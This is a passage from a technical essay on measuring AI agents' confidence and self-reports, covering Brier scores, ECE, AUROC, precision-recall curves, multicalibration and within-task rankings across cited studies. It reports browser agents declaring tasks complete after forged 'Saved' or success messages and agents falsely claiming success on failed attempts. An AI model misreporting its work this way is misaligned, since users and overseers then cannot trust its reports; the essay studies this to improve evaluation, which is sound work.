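Suppose the invented agent had given no probability on 20 of the 36 failures it rated 0.9. Without those attempts, its overconfidence gap would fall from 0.40 to about 0.28 and its Brier score from 0.378 to 0.270, while its AUROC would rise from 0.65 to 0.75, even though its work and judgement would be no better. Since the outcomes are known, the evaluator can calculate that the Brier score on all 100 attempts would lie between 0.216, if the missing probabilities were all 0, and 0.416, if they were all 1. Reports should give the number of attempts without a probability and their success rate.

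Missing probabilities also complicate comparisons, because two agents may omit them on different tasks. Chen and colleagues had this problem in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (October 2026). They compared versions of an agent that used the same model, GPT-5.5, with different *harnesses*, the prompts and software that control how the model works. Each version estimated the probability that a task could be done at all, not the probability that it would succeed at the task.

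The Brier score and ECE for the original harness and an improved one came from the same 46 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. The AUROCs came from 71 and 75 tasks.

| | Original harness | Improved harness | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 46 shared tasks | 0.186 | 0.149 | −0.037 (−0.116 to +0.040) |
| ECE, 46 shared tasks | 0.192 | 0.143 | −0.049 (−0.120 to +0.033) |
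| AUROC, 71 and 75 tasks | 0.890 | 0.880 | not paired |

Both calibration measures improved, but both intervals include zero, so the improvement could be due to chance. The ECEs are also hard to interpret because, with ten bins and 46 tasks, even a perfectly calibrated agent whose probabilities were evenly spread would score about 0.15. The two AUROCs aren't directly comparable, since a few easy or hard tasks in only one of the sets could explain a difference of 0.01.

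Using shared tasks makes the comparison fair, but the result may not apply to the other tasks. If both versions tend to omit a probability on confusing tasks, the shared set will be easier than the full one.

In the same study's retail tasks, every version gave a valid probability on all 64 tasks. Chen and colleagues resampled the tasks in 32 pairs, each with one feasible task and one that the agent could not properly complete. The original version had an AUROC of 0.631 (0.512 to 0.751), and the improved one had 0.825 (0.732 to 0.911). The paired difference was 0.193 (0.100 to 0.296), although the two versions' intervals overlap slightly. Even with only 32 pairs, this is good evidence that the improved version was better at recognising which tasks were feasible.

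## When nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails

More tasks make every measure more precise, but the base rate still affects the results. Suppose an agent claims success and states a probability of 0.95 on every attempt. This is how it would score on three large sets of tasks.

| | 95% succeed | 50% succeed | 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
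| ECE | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.4525 | 0.8575 |
| Skill score | 0 | −0.81 | −17 |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| False claims among success claims | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| False claims among all attempts | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| False claims among failures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent behaves the same way in all three columns, but only the last two rows stay the same. The share of failures that the agent claims as successes depends only on what it does when it fails. AUROC compares the agent's confidence on successes with its confidence on failures, so the number of each doesn't matter. All the other measures depend on both the agent's behaviour and the difficulty of the tasks.

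An agent that states 0.95 when 5% of its attempts succeed is badly misleading its user, and an ECE of 0.90 describes that fairly, so those measures are not at fault. Its ECE of zero in the first column is luck, because the success rate on those tasks happens to match the 0.95 it states.

A change in the base rate can even turn an overconfident agent into an underconfident one. Suppose the invented agent moves to tasks on which it succeeds 95% of the time, but still states probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on the same proportions of its successes and of its failures as before. Its mean stated probability rises only from 0.70 to 0.81, so it goes from overconfident by 0.40 to underconfident by 0.14, while its AUROC stays at 0.65.

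Its Brier score falls from 0.378 to 0.094. The reason is that, with a base rate *b*,

Brier score = *b* × (mean squared error on successes) + (1 − *b*) × (mean squared error on failures)

For the invented agent, the two errors are 0.072 and 0.509, and on the easier tasks the smaller one gets almost all the weight. The resulting score of 0.094 is close to the perfect score of 0, but it is worse than the 0.0475 the agent would get by stating 0.95 every time. Because the range from that uninformative forecast to a perfect one is less than 0.05 wide, two decimal places are too few for comparing agents on such a set.

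### Browser agents that declare nearly every task finished

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 519 tasks on copies of seven kinds of website, including a shop, an email service and a patient portal. Each agent tried every task twice, once on the normal site and once on an altered one. The alterations included near-identical decoy products, temporary errors and false "Saved" messages, all of which a competent user could detect and work around. A program then checked in the site's database whether the agent had made all the required changes and no forbidden ones.

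In one altered task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to the shop. It submitted the return, received a forged success response and declared the task finished at its fifth step, without checking the order's status.

Six of the agents read the page as text. Four of them, the Gemini and GPT agents, ended 99–100% of their altered attempts by declaring the task complete.

| Agent | Altered attempts that failed | Completion declarations that were followed by a failed check |
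|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.9% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 84.8% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.4% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.9% | 58% |

The two columns are almost identical for the first four agents because, when an agent always claims success, the false share of its claims is its failure rate. The range from 54% to 85% therefore shows that GPT-5.4 mini is worse at the tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not whether it is worse at recognising failure, since neither agent's declarations contain any information about that.

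Yin and colleagues call the last column the false-positive rate. That term usually means the share of failed attempts that an agent reports as successes, which would be close to 100% for all four.

The two Claude agents declared completion on only about 65% of attempts. Yin and colleagues conclude that these declarations were no more accurate, which is true compared with those of the Gemini agents. But the Claude agents succeeded more often on attempts they declared finished than on their attempts overall. Opus succeeded on 45% of the attempts it declared finished and on fewer than 10% of the rest, so a user could safely assume that an attempt without a declaration had failed. The Claude agents were also much slower than the others, and many of their unfinished attempts probably ran out of time, so the missing declarations don't show that they were more candid.

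An agent can declare completion either to claim success or to report that it is giving up. Most of the declarations seem to have been claims of success. In 82% of the six agents' failures that ended with a declaration and a required change missing, the agent's last piece of reasoning contained a word such as "saved", "submitted" or "successfully". This is a crude test, because "not saved" would also count.

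### Precision-recall curves

If only 5% of attempts fail, a user mostly wants help finding those few. A *precision-recall curve* shows how well an agent's confidence identifies them. The evaluator chooses a class to look for, here failures, and flags every attempt whose stated probability of success is at or below some threshold. *Recall* is the share of all failures that are flagged, and *precision* is the share of flagged attempts that failed. The curve plots precision against recall for every threshold.

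The table shows the invented agent's curve on its original tasks, where 70% of attempts fail, and on the easier ones, where 5% do.

| Flag if the stated probability is at most | Recall | Precision if 70% fail | Precision if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 90% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 49% | 85% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 70% | 5% |

In the last row, every attempt is flagged, so precision equals the share of attempts that fail. This is the baseline for an agent whose confidence contains no information. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) emphasise in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that this baseline changes with the shares of successes and failures, whereas the baseline for AUROC is always 0.5. On the easier tasks, a precision of 17% is more than three times the baseline, although five out of six flagged attempts are false alarms.

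The area under a precision-recall curve can't be interpreted without knowing which class the evaluator was looking for and the baseline for that class. If the evaluator looked for successes on the easier tasks instead of failures, precision would be between 95% and 97% at every threshold. The area under that curve, calculated by weighting each precision by the recall it adds, would be 0.97, compared with a baseline of 0.95. The area for failures would be 0.10, compared with a baseline of 0.05. The first area looks much better than the second, even though the agent and its ranking are the same.

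When failures are rare, the evaluator should score agents on finding failures, because almost any agent will score high on finding successes. *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026), which tests confidence scores for music-analysis software that rarely makes errors, uses the area for errors as a main measure and reports the area for successes "only for completeness". On very hard tasks, where successes are rare, the evaluator should score agents on finding successes instead.

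An evaluator can also fix the recall and count the false alarms. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) sets the threshold so that a method catches at least 90% of incorrect responses, then reports the share of correct responses the method also flags. Some methods reach 90% only by flagging every response, which gives them the worst possible score, 1. The invented agent would also score 1, because it gave its highest stated probability to more than half of its failures.

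Many researchers say that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure than AUROC whenever one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers that make this claim, 167 of them without a citation, and argue that it is wrong. They prove that correcting the order of two neighbouring cases raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more when the cases are near the top. The choice between the two measures should therefore depend on which mistakes do the most harm, not on how rare the class is.

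When failures are the positive class, the attempts the agent doubts most rank at the top. The precision-recall area suits a user who has time to inspect only a few attempts and wants most of them to be real failures. It is a poor choice for a user who must not miss a failure, because the dangerous failures are the ones the agent was confident about, and those rank at the bottom. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for that user.

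They also show that the area under the precision-recall curve can favour improvements in groups where the class is more common. If agents often fail at database work but rarely at text editing, selecting agents by this area may improve warnings about database failures but not about text-editing failures. The curve itself is still useful because it shows the precision at the recall a user needs.

### Reweighting the Brier score by outcome

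Another response to a lopsided base rate is to give the rarer outcome more weight in the Brier score. The evaluator multiplies the squared error by *w*₁ if the attempt succeeded and by *w*₀ if it failed. Suppose that the agent believes its chance of success is *p* and states *c*. Its expected weighted error is

*p* × *w*₁(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*) × *w*₀*c*²

This is lowest where its slope with respect to *c* is zero:

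−2*pw*₁(1 − *c*) + 2(1 − *p*)*w*₀*c* = 0

Solving for *c* gives the best report:

*c* = *pw*₁ / (*pw*₁ + (1 − *p*)*w*₀)

This equals *p* only if the weights are equal or the agent is certain. If 95% of attempts succeed and the evaluator wants successes and failures to count equally overall, each failure needs 19 times the weight of a success. The best reports are then far from the agent's real beliefs:

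| Agent's belief | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 |

A user who took the 0.17 literally would expect the attempt to fail, even though it has an 80% chance of success. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same formula applies to any strictly proper scoring rule, so switching to the logarithmic score doesn't help.

The distortion can be reversed if the weights are known. Multiplying the odds of the best report by *w*₀/*w*₁ gives the odds of the true probability. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) applied a correction of this kind to a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the correction restored the calibration lost through weighting.

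However, a correction can't recover what the weights kept a model from learning. Autor and colleagues trained image classifiers with one class weighted 99 times as heavily as the others, then trained them again without weights and adjusted the probabilities using the formula. They judged both versions by the weighted score. The version trained without weights had a 7% lower error for pneumonia and did better on average in every other comparison, by 1% to 27%. Their explanation is that a heavy weight makes a high probability for that class a good answer almost regardless of the image, so the model gains less by learning to tell images apart. The effect on the final classifications was much smaller, and sometimes zero.

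*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trained a language model to attach a confidence to each factual claim in a long answer, rewarding it for both correct claims and a good Brier score. As training went on, correct claims increasingly outnumbered incorrect ones, and the model learned to be confident about everything, with about 95% of its confidence values above 0.9. Reweighting the Brier term to give correct and incorrect claims more equal influence also did little to help.

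| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier term | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Rebalanced Brier term | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |

Always stating a confidence of 0.839 would score about 0.135, which is better than either version did. Liu and Wang attribute the rest of the problem to the training method, which compared whole answers. These differed mainly in how many of their claims were correct, which obscured the differences in calibration. AUROC rose to 0.648 when they trained the model on pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence values.

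For evaluation, it is simpler to report squared error separately for successes and failures. Readers can then combine the two errors for any base rate, and nobody has to train an agent on a score that rewards misreporting.

### Labelling errors when failures are rare

Suppose 90 of 100 attempts succeed and the agent reports every outcome correctly. The checker is slightly too strict and wrongly fails 5% of the successes, or 4.5 attempts on average. The evaluator then records 14.5 failures, and the agent claimed success on 4.5 of them. The agent therefore appears to make false claims on 31% of its failures, even though every claim was true.

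The same checker would do much less damage on harder tasks.

| True base rate | Recorded failures per 100 attempts | Of these, apparent false claims | Apparent rate among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71.5 | 1.5 | 2% |
| 50% | 52.5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 90% | 14.5 | 4.5 | 31% |
| 99% | 5.95 | 4.95 | 83% |

As an agent improves, it fails less often but the checker still makes errors, so the agent's measured honesty can get worse even if it never makes a false claim. The measured share of its success claims that are false stays at 5% in every row, because the checker always wrongly rejects 5% of the true successes.

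Errors in the recorded outcomes also lower AUROC. An agent that stated 1 on every true success and 0 on every true failure should have an AUROC of 1. At a base rate of 90%, its AUROC computed from the recorded outcomes would be 0.84, because 4.5 of the 14.5 recorded failures are true successes, on which the agent stated 1.

The opposite error, passing a failed attempt, matters most when successes are rare. If 10 of 100 attempts succeed and the checker passes 5% of the failures, 31% of the recorded successes will look like underclaims.

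Rare failures also take little work to audit. The evaluator in the example can inspect all four or five attempts on which the agent claimed success but the checker reported failure. Auditing only those attempts can only lower the measured false-claim rate, though. The evaluator should also inspect a sample of the claims that passed the check, because a checker that misses real defects makes the rate too low.

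### Comparing agents with different success rates

The share of success claims that are false can make a more capable agent look more honest than it is. To remove this effect, an evaluator can measure how often each agent claims success after succeeding and after failing, then use the formula given earlier to recalculate the share with the same base rate of success for every agent. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) shows that the same adjustment works for a whole precision-recall curve. In a simulation, the predicted curve closely matched the real one.

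The table applies the adjustment to two of the browser agents and to two of the robot-controlling agents that Lyu and colleagues tested.

| Agent | Base rate | False share of claims | False share at a base rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, browser | 44.5% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, browser | 15.2% | 85% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, robot | 73% | 5% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5, robot | 49% | 27% | 26% |

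The difference between the browser agents disappears. Astra still does better than Opus 5, but the share of Opus's claims that are false is now twice Astra's instead of five times. Astra's figure is based on only 20 failures, so that ratio is uncertain.

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) concludes from this kind of adjustment that the test set doesn't need the same base rate as real use. It needs enough cases of both outcomes to measure the two rates well, and the evaluator can then calculate the results for any base rate users are likely to see. For a very reliable agent, the evaluator has to add tasks it often fails, because a rate estimated from five failures is very imprecise, however many successes the test set includes.

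The adjustment assumes that an agent behaves the same way after failing an easy task as after failing a hard one. That is doubtful, since the AppWorld agents claimed success on a smaller share of their failures when the tasks were harder. The added tasks should therefore resemble those the agent fails in real use.

Brier scores need a different adjustment, because an agent that always states its base rate scores better the further that rate is from 50%. Giving successes and failures equal total weight can reverse this bias instead of removing it. With that weighting, an agent that always states 0.95 when 95% of its attempts succeed scores 0.4525, which is worse than the 0.25 of an agent that always states 0.5 when half succeed. The skill score is correctly zero for both agents, because neither can tell its successes from its failures.

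The skill score also clarifies a puzzling result from Liu and Wang. When their model wrote biographies, training raised the share of correct claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.239 to 0.268. They attribute the untrained model's better calibration to its lower accuracy, which went with uniformly low confidence. That might explain its lower ECE, but not its better Brier score. Always giving the base rate as the confidence would score about 0.248 before training and 0.225 afterwards. A low Brier score was therefore easier to get after training, yet the trained model did worse than this baseline, while the untrained model did slightly better. The skill score fell from about 0.04 to −0.19. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained model's confidence was taken from the probabilities of its text, while the trained model stated its confidence.

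If two agents have attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can also compare their claims on just the tasks that both failed. Neither agent then benefits from having failed at a different kind of task. But these tasks are harder than average, and two very capable agents may share only a handful of them.

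## Calibrated on average, wrong on individual tasks

An agent can be calibrated over an evaluation set and miscalibrated on every kind of task in it. Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts at easy tasks, where it succeeds 95% of the time, and 50 at hard tasks, where it succeeds 45% of the time. Before each attempt, it states a 0.7 probability of success. It succeeds on 70% of attempts overall, so its ECE is zero, but it is underconfident by 0.25 on the easy tasks and overconfident by 0.25 on the hard ones. Narrower bins wouldn't reveal this, because every attempt has the same stated probability. A user who gives the agent only hard tasks will see it fail 55% of the time while it keeps stating 0.7.

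A second agent tries two tasks ten times each. On every attempt at the first task, it states a 0.9 probability of success, and it succeeds nine times. On every attempt at the second, it states 0.1, and it succeeds once. The agent is calibrated on each task, but it is just as confident on its one failure at the first task as on its nine successes.

An evaluator needs different data to test for each kind of knowledge.

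| Kind of knowledge | What the evaluator should find | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration over all attempts | About 70% of attempts rated 0.7 succeed | One attempt per task |
| Calibration within groups | The same is true of, say, database tasks alone | One attempt per task, and a group label |
| Calibration on each task | A task rated 0.7 is solved about 7 times in 10 | Many attempts per task |
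| Knowledge of how an attempt went | Successes have higher confidence than failures at the same task | Tasks with both successes and failures |

### Calibration within groups of tasks

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a stricter form of calibration to address a fairness problem. A bank could predict that every member of a poor community has the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be calibrated for that community, but it would refuse loans to members who could easily repay them.

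They call a predictor *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated, to within a tolerance α, on every group in a chosen collection. For each group and each stated probability *c*, this means that

|*c* − average true probability among the group's members given *c*| ≤ α

with some allowance for values that few members receive. The groups can overlap, so one task could count as a database task, a Python task and a task with long instructions. The agent that always states 0.7 isn't multicalibrated on easy and hard tasks for any α below 0.25.

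Their method corrects a predictor by repeatedly finding a group and a stated value where the predictions are off, and shifting those predictions. Here it would raise the predictions for easy tasks towards 0.95 and lower those for hard tasks towards 0.45. This only works if someone can tell which group a task belongs to before knowing the outcome.

Each group must also make up at least a share γ of all cases. The number of cases the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in proportion to 1/α^5.5 and 1/γ^1.5. Halving the tolerance α therefore requires about 45 times as many cases. With a tolerance of 0.1 and groups as small as a tenth of the data, these two factors alone multiply to 10 million. This requirement is for a worst-case guarantee when correcting a large collection of groups, and checking a few groups takes far fewer cases. For example, about 100 database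 attempts rated 0.7 would give the success rate to within about 0.09.

The evaluator has to choose the groups without looking at the outcomes. Otherwise "the attempts that failed" could be a group, and an agent that stated 0.7 for those attempts would always be off by 0.7. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor could complain that its sunny days got worse forecasts than the second city's, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance.

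### Grouping loss

Meelis Kull and Peter Flach showed in 2015 how to measure the error that remains when a calibrated predictor gives the same probability to cases with different chances. They split the expected score into three parts:

expected Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The *grouping loss* is the average squared distance between each case's true probability and the average true probability of all cases given the same number. The irreducible loss is what remains even if every stated probability is exactly right. If all the easy tasks have a 95% chance of success and all the hard ones 45%, the agent that always states 0.7 has a Brier score of

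0.21 = 0 + 0.0625 + 0.1475

The grouping loss is 0.25², and the agent could remove it by telling easy tasks from hard ones. Recalibration can't remove it, because it would move every attempt rated 0.7 to the same new value.

The invented agent's Brier score after recalibration was 0.194, which is the sum of its grouping loss and its irreducible loss. We can't tell from the 100 outcomes how large each part is. If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, all 0.194 is grouping loss, and better judgment of individual tasks could remove it. If the chance of success is exactly 40% on every task rated 0.9, 20% on every task rated 0.6 and 10% on every task rated 0.2, matching the share that succeeded at each rating, the grouping loss is zero.

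*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a way to estimate a lower limit for the grouping loss from one outcome per case. The method puts cases with similar stated probabilities into bins, then uses half the cases in each bin to find a split, based on the cases' features, into regions with different success rates. On the other half, it measures how far apart those rates are and subtracts the differences that chance and the width of the bins would produce. It does not measure variation within the regions, so the true loss may be higher.

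They suggest about a dozen cases per region, so 15 bins with several regions each would require hundreds of cases. Their test sets had 30,000 images and 60,000 questions. Most of the 15 image classifiers they tested had substantial grouping loss on unusual pictures such as paintings and tattoos, but little or none on ordinary photographs. A text classifier showed the same pattern, with grouping loss only on topics it hadn't been trained on. If agents behave similarly, a calibration curve fitted on familiar tasks could hide large errors when users bring new kinds of work.

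A *grouping diagram* is more practical for a small evaluation set. Lane describes it as a reliability diagram that also marks the success rates of two groups within each bin. For the agent that always states 0.7, the point for overall success rate would lie on the diagonal, with one group's point far above it and the other's far below.

### Estimating the success rate on one task

Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that true probabilities are hard to estimate unless each case has several labels. An evaluator can get several outcomes for an agent by running it on the same task repeatedly.

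If an agent's true success rate on a task is *p* and the evaluator runs *k* attempts, the share that succeed, *ȳ*, has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). With five attempts, the standard error is at most √(0.25/5) ≈ 0.22. A task that the agent solved three times in five could easily have a true success rate of 0.4 or 0.8. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts.

Running only a few attempts per task also makes tasks look more predictable than they are. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task will succeed on five attempts in a row 59% of the time, and the evaluator will then see no sign that it ever fails.

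An evaluator who wants only the average error over many tasks can manage with few attempts at each, but chance inflates the squared gap between the stated probability *c* and *ȳ*, as it does for bins. For an agent that correctly states 0.7 on every task, five attempts per task would give an average squared gap of 0.21/5 = 0.042. That looks like a typical error of 0.20, although the agent has made none. The debiased estimator described earlier removes this bias if each task is treated as a bin:

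corrected squared gap = (*c* − *ȳ*)² − *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)/(*k* − 1)

If the agent states 0.7 and solves the task in three of five attempts, the corrected figure is 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05. If it solves the task in all five, the figure is 0.09 − 0 = 0.09. A single task's figure means little, but the figures average zero over many tasks with a true success rate of 0.7. For the agent that states 0.7 on both easy and hard tasks, five attempts per task would give about 0.092 without the correction and 0.0625, the true value, with it.

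The formula assumes that the agent states the same probability on every attempt at a task, as it might if asked before starting. If the stated probability varies, the evaluator can take the difference between stated probability and outcome on each attempt, average the differences, square the average, and subtract 1/*k* times the sample variance of the differences.

### Ranking tasks and ranking attempts

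The second agent's 20 attempts include ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher stated probability in 81 pairs, the failure has the higher in one, and the two are tied in 18. Counting each tie as half, the agent's pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. The 18 tied pairs are also the only pairs in which both attempts are at the same task, so the *within-task AUROC*, which compares only same-task pairs, is 0.5.

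The numbers match a real case in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026), where an agent tried to fix two bugs in the web framework Django ten times each, and fixed one nine times and the other once. Someone who knew those two success rates could reach an AUROC of 0.90 without looking at any of the attempts. The probabilities don't need to be calibrated. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives the same example with scores of 1 and 0, and the AUROC is still 0.90.

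In general, if *w* is the share of pairs that compare attempts at the same task,

pooled AUROC = *w* × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC across tasks)

For the two Django bugs, *w* is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In one set of 500 coding tasks with ten attempts each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a *w* of about 0.0007. Ranking each task's attempts perfectly instead of randomly would add only 0.0003 to the pooled AUROC. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) derives the same formula and notes that *w* is zero with one attempt per task.

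If the set contains repeated attempts at the same tasks, the invented agent's AUROC of 0.65 therefore mostly measures how well its stated probabilities rank different tasks. Suppose the 100 attempts were five at each of 20 tasks, and the agent stated the same probability every time it attempted a given task. At most 96 of the 2,100 pairs would compare attempts at the same task, and all of those would be ties.

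Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both kinds of AUROC for programs that predict failure from the record of an agent's work, including message lengths, errors and repeated actions. These predictions are separate from the agent's own stated confidence. The table gives results for 80,036 coding attempts by three Llama 3 models.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
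| The model's failure rate on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| The first 5 turns of the attempt | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| The first 20 turns of the attempt | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The last row covers only the 35,554 attempts that lasted that long, so part of the rise could come from excluding shorter attempts. On 67,074 attempts by a stronger coding model, the within-task figure stayed at chance throughout the first 20 turns, although the pooled figure was about 0.67.

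Bulut found an even larger contrast in a language model solving maths problems. A predictor that read the model's internal state after the first four tokens (pieces of text) had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496. The predictor had apparently learned to recognise hard problems. A follow-up predictor fitted separately to each problem found a real signal on three of the 22. On two of those, failed responses were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

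Bulut shows that estimating a task's difficulty from the success rate of the *other* attempts at it always gives a within-task AUROC of zero. If an agent solves a task nine times in ten, each success has eight successes among the other nine attempts, while the failure has nine, so the failure ranks above every success. The zero is a result of the arithmetic, and the fair reference for a predictor that knows only the task is 0.5.

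Evaluators also weight tasks differently when they average. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give every pair equal weight, so a task solved five times in ten (25 pairs) counts almost three times as much as one solved nine times in ten (9 pairs). *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* gives every question equal weight. Bulut's figure was 0.496 when weighted by failures and 0.515 when weighted by pairs, which is a small difference, but the choice could matter more with few tasks.

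Finally, the comparison has to hold both the task and the agent fixed. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) pooled attempts by several agents and found that giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715, because some agents are better than others.

### What Hathidara's agent learned

In October 2026, Hathidara made these distinctions for an agent's own stated confidence. The results described earlier came from one recorded attempt per game, so they couldn't separate differences between tasks from differences between attempts at the same task. Hathidara also trained Qwen2.5-7B while it acted in ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks. In each of 120 rounds, the agent tried four tasks six times each. At every step it stated the probability that the attempt would succeed, and a reward based on the Brier score compared this with the final outcome.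 Hathidara tested four versions of the reward and a control that didn't reward accurate confidence.

Hathidara then computed four AUROCs on 128 new tasks:

- *Pooled* AUROC compares any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one.
- *Between-task* AUROC first replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so that only differences between tasks count.
- *Within-task* AUROC compares steps only from attempts at the same task.
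- *Depth-matched* within-task AUROC also requires the two steps to have the same number.

Step number matters because successful attempts usually end early, while failed ones can run to the 30-step limit. Ranking the untrained agent's steps only from earliest to latest gave a pooled AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for ranking them by the agent's confidence. Within the first three steps, step number was no better than chance (0.499).

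| AUROC | Untrained agent | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Depth-matched within-task, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

All four pooled gains were statistically significant. The between-task AUROC rose in every version, but only the largest gain was significant. The within-task AUROC, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test, did not rise significantly above the untrained agent's. On tasks with both successes and failures before and after training, it fell by 0.026 to 0.092. But each version had only 7 to 13 such tasks, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

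The training method may explain why the agent learned more about tasks. When all six attempts at a task end the same way, the reward can only raise or lower the agent's confidence on that task as a whole.

The agent mainly learned to recognise hard tasks sooner. At its first step, before any feedback, its pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700 with training. The untrained agent could already rank tasks well after a few steps, so training helped much less by then. If a user had kept only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, 36% of attempts would have succeeded with the untrained agent and 35–36% with the trained ones. Users who acted on only the most confident tenth of early steps would have gained more, because the share of those steps that came from successful attempts rose from 49% to 56–66%.

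Much of the fall in ECE mentioned earlier, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 over all steps, came from learning the base rate. The untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to those attempts because the failed ones were longer. Its mean stated probability was 0.475, and training lowered this to between 0.08 and 0.16.

The Brier score over all steps fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but always stating the step-level base rate, which ranged from 4.6% to 5.7%, would also score in that range. The trained agents' probabilities were therefore about as accurate as a constant over whole attempts. They were slightly more accurate in the first three steps, scoring 0.137 to 0.157 compared with 0.151 to 0.162 for a constant.

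TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, was a partial exception. On the tasks that allowed a comparison, training raised the within-task AUROC by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps. Both gains were significant, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt. Every attempt at a task starts from the same observation, so a gain at the first step can only come from the agent judging the action it has just chosen.

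This is weak evidence that the agent learned to judge its attempts. Its within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose only from 0.476 to 0.506 across all usable tasks, and the control reached 0.517. Hathidara doesn't attribute the gain to the calibration reward, because training also made the agent state its confidence in a readable form more often.

### Confidence within a single run

*EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) reports a similar-sounding measure called *within-trajectory AUROC*. Eight models each made one attempt at each of 100 household tasks and repeatedly reported on their progress. The measure compares correct and incorrect reports from the same attempt, so it shows how well a model distinguishes between them but not whether it would recognise the better of two attempts.

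| Type of report during the work | Pooled AUROC | Within-trajectory AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Which requirements are met now | 0.63 to 0.93 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Whether the last action helped | 0.53 to 0.83 | 0.50 to 0.82 |
| Which requirements will be met at the end | 0.72 to 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.87 |

The figures within attempts are about as high as the pooled ones, so these models were doing more than recognising easy tasks. When forecasting the final result, five of the eight models did better within attempts than across them.

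Timing could explain some of this. An attempt's final result is fixed, so a forecast can only go from wrong to right if the model revises it, and the forecasts became more accurate as the work went on. A model that simply grew more confident with each step would get a good within-trajectory AUROC for its forecasts. Comparing reports made at the same step, as Hathidara's depth-matched measure does, would rule this out but requires several attempts at each task.

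### Is it enough to know which tasks will fail?

Someone deciding which tasks to give an agent, or which model to use for them, only needs to know how often it fails at each task. This can also be enough to decide whether to accept finished work. A user of the agent that tried two tasks could accept everything rated 0.9 and be wrong 10% of the time.

The value of such knowledge depends on *ρ*, the share of variance due to differences between tasks, which was about 0.66 in the repeated coding attempts described earlier. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found about 0.70 for 17 models on LiveClawBench, a benchmark covering ten kinds of work. If an agent stated its exact success rate on every task, its skill score would equal *ρ*. The best skill score in Mammen and colleagues' comparison of confidence methods was 0.31. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that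 confidence estimates could improve a lot without any knowledge of individual attempts.

On LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested how much the record of an attempt adds to the task's history.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of the model's other attempts at the task | 0.894 | 0.103 |
| Full record of the current attempt | 0.726 | 0.211 |
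| Both | 0.923 | 0.103 |

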